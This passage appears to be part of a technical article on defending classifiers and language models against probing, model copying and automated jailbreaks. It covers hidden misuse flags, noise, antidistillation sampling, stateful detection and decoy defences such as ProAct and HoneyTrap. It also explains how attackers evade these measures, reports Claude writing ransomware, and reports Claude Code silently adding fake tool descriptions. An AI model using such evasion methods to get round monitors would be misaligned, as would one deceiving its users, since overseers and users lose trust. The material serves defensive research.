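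On the model Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

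Two articles on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) and *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), report that users don't see the assessment and that it doesn't become part of the later conversation. They also report that each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with several high-risk flags to Anthropic's safety staff.

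According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also tested using the assessments to block conversations immediately. Blocking reduced the attackers' successes only from 19 of 24 misuse tasks (79%) to 13 (54%), because a blocked attacker could see which message had triggered the block and try different wording. When Anthropic kept the flags hidden, the system flagged 21 of the 24 attempts.

Those results measure different things, because blocking prevented six successful attacks, while a hidden flag prevents nothing until someone acts on it. In one of the article's examples, Claude wrote a ransomware program that could spread to other computers, then gave the conversation the highest risk score, 10. If the account were closed the next day, the user would still have the program. Hidden flags are more useful against someone who needs the service for weeks, such as a gang running a scam, than against someone who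 needs a single answer.

A lot of misuse can build up before anyone acts. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, though Claude may have refused some of those requests.

A service can both refuse a request and flag the conversation. Claude still refuses some requests openly, and the system flags those conversations too. The refusal gives the attacker some feedback, but doesn't reveal the risk score or how close the account is to being closed.

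Anthropic has published how the system works, so attackers know that getting an answer doesn't mean they have gone undetected. They can still open several accounts, try a different approach on each, and see which accounts Anthropic closes. This is the parallel search from the threshold example, with a delay of at least several hours. Its cost again depends on the price of an account.

Business customers whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their conversations were exempt from the hidden assessments, according to 凤凰网. In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a tool for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool helps them spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage.

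A false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong flags for every million harmless conversations. Waiting for several flags before acting removes most random errors. If errors were independent, a user with 20 harmless conversations in a day would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more false flags. But a security researcher who asks similar questions all day could trigger the same error each time. 凤凰网 reports that administrators can add approved security research to a list of exceptions. Users who don't know the system has flagged them have no reason to ask for an exception until they lose their accounts.

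## Adding noise or error to every answer

A defender can alter the classifier's answers, but one who can't tell who is probing has to alter everyone's. Lowd and Meek considered a spam filter that gives inconsistent responses. They accepted that this would defeat their own search programs, which treat every answer as correct, but doubted that it would work in general. If the filter misclassifies messages at random, a spammer can send more test messages and average out the errors.

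### What repetition costs the attacker

Take a filter that flips 20% of its answers, independently each time. The spammer sends the same probe nine times and goes with the majority, which is wrong only if at least five of the nine answers are wrong. The probability of that is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.02.

Nine probes therefore cut the error from 20% to 2%. Finding the secret payment limit took ten truthful answers. With nine probes at each step, the search takes 90 probes and succeeds about 82% of the time, and with 21 at each step, it takes 210 and succeeds 99% of the time.

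A cleverer attacker can manage with fewer. If the filter flips a share e of its answers, each answer gives the attacker at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

is the binary entropy, the average uncertainty about whether a given answer is one of the false ones. Dividing the ten bits needed for the payment limit by the information per answer gives a rough minimum for the number of probes.

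| Answers flipped | Information per answer | Minimum probes to find the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 |

A filter that is wrong 90% of the time reveals as much as one that is wrong 10% of the time, because the attacker can reverse every answer. The attacker can find out which kind of filter it is by sending an obviously harmless message a few times.

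Adding errors to every answer harms honest users too much for how little it slows the attacker. Giving honest users a wrong answer 10% of the time less than doubles the attacker's work. To make the attacker send 34 times as many probes, the filter would have to be wrong 40% of the time, and nobody would use it.

### Errors that stay the same

An attacker gains nothing by repeating a message if the filter always gives that message the same answer. The filter could do this by computing each error from a secret key and the exact text of the message.

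The spammer can then send slightly different messages. "Lunch" has no weight in the toy filter, so adding it changes the text but not the score, and the new text gets a new random draw. Nine versions with different neutral words are as useful to the spammer as nine repeats with a new draw each time. The defender could give similar messages the same error, but then honest messages of that kind would also get the wrong answer every time.

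Deliberate errors do more direct harm in a mail filter, because the answer a spammer sees is where the message ended up, so falsifying it can mean delivering spam. If the filter delivers 20% of the messages it should block, fresh errors let a fifth of a spam campaign through without any probing. Fixed errors may be even worse, because the spammer can try different versions of the pitch until one gets through, which takes five tries on average, and then send that version to every mailbox that uses the same key.

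Lowd and Meek also considered making more errors near the decision boundary, where the spammer searches. This would spare messages that are clearly spam or clearly legitimate, but they warned that it could reveal how close a message is to the boundary. Suppose the toy filter flips 30% of its answers for messages that score within one point of the threshold, and none elsewhere. If the spammer sends ten copies of a message from that band, there is a 97% chance that the answers will differ, while ten copies of any other message always get the same answer. The spammer can therefore tell a score of 4 from a score of 6, which would get the same label from a truthful filter that gives only labels.

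### Random noise against small changes

Noise works better against an attacker who relies on tiny differences between scores. Many attacks on image classifiers compare the scores of two almost identical images to find which change brings the image closer to the boundary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, pointed out that these attacks depend on each score belonging to exactly the image the attacker sent. They added a little random noise to every image before classifying it, and reported that this protected the classifier against eight attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

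Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise, ν, relative to the size of the small step, μ, by which the attacker changes the image. Each changes the score roughly in proportion to its size, so when ν is much larger than μ, the attacker is mostly measuring noise. Their upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs grows as (ν/μ + 0.71)², so it is about 39 times higher when the noise is ten times the step than when the two are equal.

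An attacker who knows this can take larger steps. NES, a common attack, almost never failed when its step was as large as the noise. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated how well small noise protects a classifier because it overlooked attackers who enlarge their steps. But larger steps also make the attack cruder. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

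Averaging helps the attacker here too, but the average of many noisy answers is the classifier's typical score in the area around an image, which can differ from its score for the image itself. Repeats also use up queries. When attackers had a total of 10,000 queries, asking each question ten times cut the failure rate of one attack, Square, from 30% to 12% on small photographs. On ImageNet, the same number of repeats raised the failure rate of another attack, NES, from 76% to 78%, perhaps because it left fewer queries for the search.

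Qin and colleagues then let the attackers tune the step size and the number of repeats. The table gives results for one classifier of small photographs. The last column is for whichever of seven attacks failed least often, since an attacker would choose that one.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Failure rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.6% | 0% |
| Original, with noise | 93.6% | 5% |
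| Trained on noisy images, with more noise | 92.4% | 38% |
| Trained on attack images, without noise | 89.5% | 48% |
| Trained on attack images, with more noise | 87.4% | 73% |

Noise alone achieved little against NES, the best attack. It stopped one attempt in 20 and nearly doubled the average number of queries in a successful attack, from 466 to 843, but it also nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary images, from 3.4% to 6.4%. Noise was more useful when added to a classifier that was already hard to fool, where it raised the attack's failure rate from 48% to 73% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

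Some other defences classify many noisy copies of each input and return the majority label, which keeps the answers stable for honest users. Qin and colleagues note that this helps the attacker estimate more accurately, because the defender has already averaged over the noise.

Researchers were still proposing defences against these attacks in 2026, including *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). All three are designed to stop attackers who can read scores, so they matter less to a service that returns only labels.

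### Misleading someone who trains a copy

Tramèr and colleagues had found that rounding probabilities did little to stop people from copying simple models. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found in *Prediction Poisoning* that even removing the probabilities often did little to protect image classifiers. Their attackers sent 50,000 images and trained a copy on the answers, aiming to roughly match the original's accuracy, which takes less information than recovering its exact weights. When the attackers got only labels, the copy's accuracy was 0.2 points lower on a task with ten kinds of object and up to 23.4 points lower on a task with 200 species of bird.

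Prediction poisoning alters the classifier's probabilities to misdirect the training of an attacker's copy as much as possible. A model learns from an example by moving its weights in the direction that makes the given answer more likely. The defender tries to choose an altered answer that pushes the copy's weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would have given.

The defender doesn't have the copier's model, so it uses a stand-in with random weights. For each query, the defender computes the true probabilities and works out how training on each possible class label would change the stand-in's weights. It then picks the class whose weight change differs most in angle from the change the true probabilities would cause, and shifts probability toward that class until the total shift reaches a fixed limit.

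Suppose the true answer for an image is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% bird, and "bird" is the most misleading class. With a budget of 0.6, the defender returns 47% cat, 13% dog and 40% bird. The label is still "cat", so a user who only wants the label is unaffected. With a budget of 0.9, the answer becomes 35% cat, 10% dog and 55% bird, and the label is wrong.

On handwritten digits, the defence cut the accuracy of the strongest attacker's copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the original's by less than one point. On the bird species, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the original lost two points. Random noise had to lower the original's accuracy far more to hurt the copy as much. But the defence more often slowed the copier's learning than reversed it. At settings that kept the original within ten points of its normal accuracy on the ten kinds of object, the altered answers turned the direction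 of training by an average of about 25 degrees, and any turn under 90 degrees still moves the copy partly the right way.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested ways a copier might get round the defence. Sending each image several times didn't help, and neither did sending cropped or mirrored versions. The errors probably don't cancel out across versions because the defender chooses them all for the same purpose, whereas they would if each version got its own fixed, random error.

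The copier's best response was to ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. Against a version of the defence that never changed a label, this restored the copy's accuracy, in the best case fully. Against the version that could change labels, the copy was still nine points less accurate. The remaining protection must have come from the changed labels, which honest users also received.

A defender has fewer ways to mislead an attacker when the classifier has only two classes. Orekondy and colleagues tested classifiers with at least ten classes, so the probabilities could be shifted in many wrong directions. A spam filter can only shift probability toward "allow" or "block". This makes the filter look more or less confident, and a large enough shift toward the other class reverses its decision.

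Later work improved both attacks and defenses. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes a way to copy a classifier using only its labels, and this attack got past prediction poisoning better than the others in the paper's comparison. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) found alterations that disturbed the copier's training more than prediction poisoning did. It also notes that OpenAI and AI21 were by then protecting their models more simply, by returning only the few highest probabilities.

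### Altering a language model's text

A copier can train another model on a language model's text answers. Researchers call this distillation. The answers often include the model's reasoning, so the copy can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. A defender who alters the text has to keep it useful to the people who asked for it.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering answers. The attacker trained a smaller model of the same family on the answers to 10,000 prompts and did not try to get round the defences. The table shows the effect of some of the defences on competition mathematics.

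| Change to the answers | Accuracy of the answers users get | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 72% | 69% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 60% | 67% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 68% | 64% |
| Reasoning removed | 13% | 31% |

The third row shows the worst trade-off, with users losing 18 points and the copy losing about one. The copier never repeated a question, but training on thousands of answers probably had the same effect as repetition, because correct answers reinforce one another and wrong ones don't.

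Removing the reasoning was the only change that hurt the copy badly, and it hurt users more. The size of the users' loss is odd, because in Jiang's description the model writes out its reasoning before the defence deletes it, so the deletion shouldn't change the final answer. If the deletion also damaged the answers, some of the copy's loss may have come from training on bad answers rather than from the missing reasoning. None of the nine defences did much to stop the copy from learning to write programs, perhaps because a program already contains the method for solving the problem.

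Jiang did not test defences that choose their changes by predicting the effect on the copier. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of these. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. This defence raises the probability of tokens that would make bad training material.

To find those tokens, the defender keeps two versions of a small stand-in for the copier. One is the ordinary model. The other has had its weights moved a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task the defender wants to protect. The bonus for a token is

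λ × [ log p(token, worse version) − log p(token, ordinary version) ] / ε,

where λ sets the strength of the defence. A token that the worse version prefers gets a positive bonus, and for small ε the bonus is close to the harm that training on the token would do to the stand-in. The defender adds it to the logarithm of the token's normal probability. A bonus of 0.5 for the less likely of two tokens turns a 60–40 choice into about 48–52.

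In tests on mathematics problems, the original model could still answer 70% correctly while producing text that made a copy trained on it worse than before the training. Making the original's choices more random had the same effect on the copy only when the original's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

Measuring only the accuracy of final answers understates the harm to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which the final answer was right but the reasoning contained meaningless tokens or switched to another language. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also reports loops of repeated tokens. These faults spoil the reasoning for users who want to check it, and they show someone trying to copy the model that the defender has altered the text.

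### Copiers who adapt

Two studies in 2026 tested antidistillation sampling against copiers who did more than train on the outputs as received. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) first deleted the repeated passages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries or knowledge of the defence.

They then asked again whenever an answer was wrong. The copier had 5,231 school mathematics problems. With twice that many queries, the copy recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings they tested, all of which left the original at least 70% accurate. The problems came with known solutions, so the copier could tell which answers to replace. Identifying wrong answers would be harder with essays or advice.

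Limiting queries is difficult because honest users also ask again when they get a wrong answer. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the copier as many queries per problem as an honest user would need, on average, to get a correct answer. At the defence's stronger settings, this was enough for a nearly complete recovery. Strengthening the defence makes honest users retry more, so a defender who wants to keep those users has to allow the copier more queries too.

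Some services let users choose the first words of the model's reply. Forcing every reply to begin with "First" raised the copy's accuracy by about five more points, because the text that followed was less disturbed. Anthropic had removed this option from its newer models.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) gave the copier no extra queries. It estimated how much each answer would improve the copy's performance on a set of test problems, and gave the most useful answers more weight in training. It gave very little weight to an answer that broke down into repeating the word "raiding".

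They also proposed a cheaper defence, product of experts, which mixes the original model with a weaker stand-in for the copier. The probability of each token is proportional to

p(token, original)^(1 − γ) × p(token, stand-in)^γ,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. This makes the original less likely to write the things that it knows and the stand-in doesn't. The table shows the results on school mathematics.

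| Defence | Accuracy of the original | Copy, ordinary training | Copy, weighted training | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks like a good trade when the copier uses ordinary training, since users lose five points and the copier loses 23. When the copier uses weighted training, both lose about five. Product of experts does slightly better in that case, with users losing six points and the copier seven, and it leaves the reasoning easier to check. An adaptive copier could do at least as well as these figures show, because Allouah and colleagues did not let theirs ask again or clean up the text.

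Other defences rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that its rewriting disrupts copying while keeping the information, which seems to contradict Jiang's result for paraphrasing. The results may differ because Jiang paraphrased the answers of a model with its long reasoning mode switched off, while the 2025 method is for models that produce long reasoning, often with self-talk. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also relies on rewriting, but Allouah and colleagues tested this approach and found that it could seriously damage the reasoning users see.

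A copier can respond by rewriting the text again. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning and reports that the changed text still harmed the copy after being rewritten by DIPPER, a 2023 program that paraphrases whole paragraphs. Copiers now have much better language models for rewriting.

The large companies mostly withhold their models' reasoning instead of corrupting it. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries, though Allouah and colleagues found that a copy could still learn something from commercial models' summaries. Libon and colleagues also describe falsification in a product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, whose leaked source code showed that the service silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions.

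## Giving false answers only to suspected attackers

Adding errors to every answer misleads honest users along with attackers, so a defender can instead look for clients who seem to be probing and give false answers only to them. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, suggested an early version of this design for image classifiers. Their program, also called PRADA, looks for clients who are trying to copy the classifier. Once it finds one, the classifier could return its second or third choice of class. The attacker might then believe that a small change to an image had moved it across the decision boundary, and would put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Juuti and colleagues tested the detection but not the false answers.

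### Comparing queries with earlier ones

An attacker who searches for the decision boundary sends many nearly identical inputs. In the toy spam search, probes 4 to 7 are the same message with at most one word added. They look suspicious only together, so stateful detection stores past queries and compares each new one with them to find such groups.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this as a general defence against evasion. The system keeps each account's recent images and flags a new image if its average distance to the most similar earlier ones is below a threshold. An attacker could try to make repeated probes look different by rotating or shifting the image, so a neural network first turns each image into a short list of numbers that such changes barely affect. The defender can close a flagged account at once, or wait for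 a random number of further queries to hide which query was flagged.

PRADA also examines one client at a time. It measures how far each image is from the client's earlier images of the same class. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. A program that generates probes by taking fixed-size steps produces a spike at that step size instead. PRADA needs 100 queries before it can test the shape of the curve. On handwritten digits, it caught two copying attacks within 140 queries and a third, much slower one after 5,560. But *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA misses later attacks that use natural photographs, because the distances between those photographs also look normal.

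Attackers can avoid these checks by spreading their probes over several accounts, but this raises the cost of the attack. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one defence forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model. At $20 an account, that would come to $1,300.

Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. Storing and comparing millions of whole images would take too long, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Blacklight rounds them, slides a window of 20 numbers along the list one step at a time, and computes a hash (a scrambled value that nobody can reverse) at each of the 3,053 positions. It keeps 50 of these hashes,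 chosen by numerical order, as the fingerprint.

If an attacker changes one number in the image, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change. On average, at most about 0.3 of the 50 hashes that Blacklight keeps are affected (50 × 20 / 3,053), so the fingerprints of the original and changed images are nearly identical. Unrelated images have very few hashes in common. Blacklight also mixes a secret value into the hashes, so an attacker can't predict which hashes it will keep.

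In the tests, Blacklight recognised four of the five attacks after two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. It rejected every query it recognised, and no attack succeeded. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that later attacks have got past Blacklight, and warns that honest clients can also send series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. The PRADA setting that caught every attack on a traffic-sign classifier also raised many false alarms on sequences of photographs of a road sign taken from an approaching car.

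Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that detecting attacks on language models by grouping similar queries largely stops existing automated attacks, but that attackers can adapt to it.

### Most flagged clients may be honest

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest clients if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million clients, of whom 100 are attackers. Its detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest clients. The service then sends false answers to 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest clients. Only

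95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

of the clients it deceives are attackers. The table shows how this share depends on the false-positive rate.

| Honest clients wrongly flagged | Honest clients deceived | Attackers deceived | Attackers' share of those deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The result also depends on how common attackers are. If 10,000 of the million clients were attackers, the original detector would cause 9,500 attackers and 990 honest clients to receive false answers, so 91% of the recipients would be attackers.

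Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. A rate per image can also mean a much higher rate per client. If the errors were independent, an honest client who sent 100 images would have a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for several alarms would reduce such errors but give the attacker more true answers in the meantime.

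Small tests can't show that a detector is accurate enough. With suitable settings, PRADA raised no false alarms for 30 simulated honest clients, but a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of clients would pass that test more often than not.

The harm to a wrongly flagged client depends on how the defender replies. Li, Shan and colleagues considered giving attackers "misguided outputs" but rejected their queries instead. Misleading an attacker takes more computation and record-keeping, and the defender has to avoid giving a useful answer by mistake. Rejection also does little harm to honest users, who lose one answer and know they have lost it. A defender who still wants to give false answers can try to limit them to cases where an honest user would lose little, or look for a test that honest users almost never fail.

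### Wrong labels for unusual images

The first of these approaches appears in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019). The defence judges each image separately instead of looking for suspicious clients. People who copy a classifier often don't have the kind of data it was trained on, so they send whatever images they can find or generate. An attacker copying a classifier of dog breeds, for example, might send photographs of cats. The classifier is usually less confident about such images, so the defence treats low confidence as a sign of copying. This lets it respond to attacks that use natural photographs, which PRADA misses.

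The defender trains a second model, the misinformation model, to give the correct class as little probability as possible. The service then returns

(1 − α) × real answer + α × false answer, with α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(c − τ))),

where c is the real model's confidence in its first choice and τ is the threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes this work almost like a switch. If the threshold is 0.90, the answer is more than 99.99% real at a confidence of 0.91 and more than 99.99% false at 0.89.

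Prediction poisoning, the earlier defence that shifts probability toward a misleading class, changes the answers to all queries, but the changed answers are still related to the true ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared it with Adaptive Misinformation on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, using an attacker who sent 50,000 unrelated images. At settings that left the original classifier about 91% accurate, the attacker's copy reached 63.6% accuracy under prediction poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation.

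The original was 98.2% accurate without a defence, so this level of protection lowered accuracy for honest users by about seven points. Across all the tests, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence could lower a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. The advantage over prediction poisoning was small against another attack, which generated its images from 150 genuine examples and could train on the labels alone.

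These losses are only for honest users whose images resemble the training data. An honest user with an unusual photograph would get a deliberately wrong label. Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss attackers who know of the defence, but did not test the defence against them. Such an attacker could try to use only the confident answers, so the two researchers suggest making the false answers look as confident as the real ones. This would also remove the low confidence that might have warned an honest user not to rely on a false label.

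The method is also less suited to a filter that only allows or blocks, because an attacker who can tell which answers are false can reverse them.

### Honeypots that identify attackers

A decoy can also help a defender find attackers. In the honeypot that Barreno and colleagues sketched in 2006, a network monitor seems to permit a particular intrusion. The defender watches for that intrusion, and a sudden increase in attempts shows that someone has been probing. Honest clients have little reason to send an intrusion, so this test could have a much lower false-positive rate than one that looks for similar queries. The defender would have to keep the intrusion from doing damage, perhaps by directing it to an isolated machine.

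Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, sells a similar product. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced it as a defence against crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that ignore a site's instructions to stay away. If the site's owner has turned on AI Labyrinth and Cloudflare detects such a crawler, it serves the crawler a series of linked, AI-written pages. DailyAI's *Cloudflare weaponizes AI against web crawlers* (2025) describes the pages as realistic but full of irrelevant information. The crawler's owner pays to collect and process them but gets none of the site's real content.

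Cloudflare says it traps unwanted crawlers in an AI maze instead of blocking them because a block can alert the crawler's operator, who then changes tactics (The Decoder, *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*). For the same reason, Facebook let suspected phishers see their own messages that it had hidden from other users.

The maze also provides a second test of whether a visitor is a bot. The Register's *Cloudflare builds an AI to lead AI scraper bots* (2025) quotes the company's engineers as saying that no real person would follow four links into AI-generated nonsense. Cloudflare therefore records the characteristics of visitors who do and adds them to its list of known bad actors.

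A second test can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose the detector in the earlier example sends its 95 attackers and 1,000 honest clients into a maze. If 80% of the attackers but only 1% of the honest clients go four links deep, the defender's list contains 76 attackers and 10 honest clients, so attackers make up 88% of it instead of 9%. The other 990 honest clients have still seen a false page, but the defender has no reason to keep deceiving them.

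### How a decoy can do more than a refusal

A refusal tells the attacker to try again, while an apparent success gives the attacker a reason to stop. Suppose a safety filter catches 80% of attempts to get a harmful answer, and an attacker makes up to ten attempts. If the filter refuses each attempt it catches, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Now suppose the filter replies with decoy answers that convince the attacker 90% of the time. The attacker tries again only if the filter catches the attempt and the decoy fails, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance of eventually getting a real answer falls to

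0.2 / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 22%.

The filter recognises harmful requests no better than before, but now it usually has to catch the attacker only once. The calculation treats the attempts as independent and assumes that the attacker accepts a convincing answer without checking it. An attacker who expects decoys might check.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to answer a request that it should refuse. Many jailbreak attacks are automated. One language model writes a request, the target model responds, and a third model judges whether the response is harmful enough to count as a success. If it isn't, the first model revises the request and tries again. The search stops when the judge finds a success, so a decoy response that fools the judge is enough to end it.

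### ProAct: ending the search early

ProAct, a defence that Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) present in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, is designed to give false answers only to suspected attackers. They report that, of 100 successful attacks on a model behind an ordinary filter, 12% succeeded at the first step, 36% had succeeded by the third and all had succeeded by the fifth. They attribute the rise to what the attacker learned from refusals. Some of it would have happened anyway, because each attempt is another chance to succeed, but a false answer that ends the search prevents both further learning and further attempts.

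ProAct has three components, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

- The refusal monitor reads the target model's response. If the target has answered the request, the user receives that answer unchanged. If the target has refused, the monitor writes a summary of the topic in a few words.
- The defender writes a decoy that looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing useful. One kind is a meaningless string of symbols that supposedly encodes instructions. The defender sees only the summary, not the full request, which makes it less likely to write a genuine answer by accident.
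- The surrogate evaluator plays the part of the attacker's judge. If the decoy doesn't convince it, it explains why, and the defender tries again until the decoy passes or the defender runs out of attempts.

Left free to choose its own kind of decoy, the defender convinced the evaluator 91% of the time, after about two attempts on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models: two versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They used four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. Three of the attacks make each attempt in a single message, while the fourth, X-Teaming, develops it over a conversation. The table shows success rates averaged over all the models and sets of requests.

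| Attack | Success without ProAct | Success with ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

On one set of requests, Zhao and colleagues also found that about 70% of the successful defences came from the attacker's judge accepting a decoy, which ended the search. In the rest, the attack failed without the judge accepting a decoy.

ProAct does nothing if the target model answers a harmful request without refusing. This may explain why it worked less well against X-Teaming, which can approach a harmful subject gradually. On one set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against the smaller Qwen model fell only from 97% to 78%. Adding a filter that checked the target's responses gave ProAct more chances to act. X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini at most 2% of the time on any set of requests when both defences were used, compared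 with 8% to 26% with the filter alone.

The attacks kept their original settings, and nobody adapted them to detect decoys. The defence also had an advantage that a real defender might lack, because its evaluator and the attackers' judges used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, by default. But the decoys' success did not depend entirely on this match. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full compliance with the harmful request, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini gave a sample of decoys an average of 4.80, and one based on the stronger GPT-5 gave them 4.52.

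To test the effect on ordinary use, Zhao and colleagues measured how well two of the models followed harmless instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. The scores were identical with and without ProAct. This is unsurprising, because ProAct changes an answer only after a refusal and models seldom refuse such instructions. The monitoring added an average of 374 input tokens and about three output tokens to each request. The test doesn't cover honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses, for example, might receive a decoy written to look like real information instead of a refusal.

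### HoneyTrap: using up the attacker's effort

A defender can also try to keep the attacker busy. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, designed a defence against jailbreaks that start with harmless questions and become more harmful over a conversation. It answers ordinary questions normally, but draws suspected attackers into a longer conversation that leads nowhere. Four language-model agents share the work:

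- The Threat Interceptor assesses each message and responds to suspicious ones with a short delay and a vague reply.
- The Misdirection Controller writes detailed, technical-sounding replies that suggest the attacker is close to success but give no usable information.
- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and identifies the attacker's methods.
- The System Harmonizer checks the other agents' work and decides how strongly to respond, so the deception can increase as the evidence of an attack grows.

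The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by 2026. Li, Lin and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns, using seven methods, such as role play and gradual changes of topic. They compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add safety instructions or other protective text to the prompt. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation scored at least 4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

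| Model | Attack success, best other defence | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Conversations with a "misleading" reply, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts a reply as misleading if the reply scored exactly 2 for harmfulness, which doesn't show whether an attacker believed it.

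The evidence that HoneyTrap wastes attackers' resources has a similar weakness. On GPT-3.5-turbo, conversations used 39% to 62% more tokens than with the other defences, but longer replies use more tokens even if they don't persuade anyone to continue. Li, Lin and colleagues also report that attackers used 19.8 times as many computational resources as in "baseline scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with the smaller increase in tokens. A set of prepared conversations can't show whether vague replies would keep real attackers talking for longer.

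The defender also uses more computing resources. HoneyTrap's agents take 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per interaction, and the system handles 1.8 requests per second, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4 alone. This matters most if an attacker can send messages easily, because the defender must run several models for each one.

Li, Lin and colleagues used another 100 harmless conversations to test the effect on ordinary users. Average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.1 for Llama 3.1 to 8.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini. They conclude that the defence did not reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

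They also describe a test against "adaptive" attackers, in which success rates ranged from 2% to 17%. These attackers put the whole attack into one carefully written message instead of spreading it over a conversation. They did not know the defence used decoys, and they did not try to detect them.

### Decoys that need less detection

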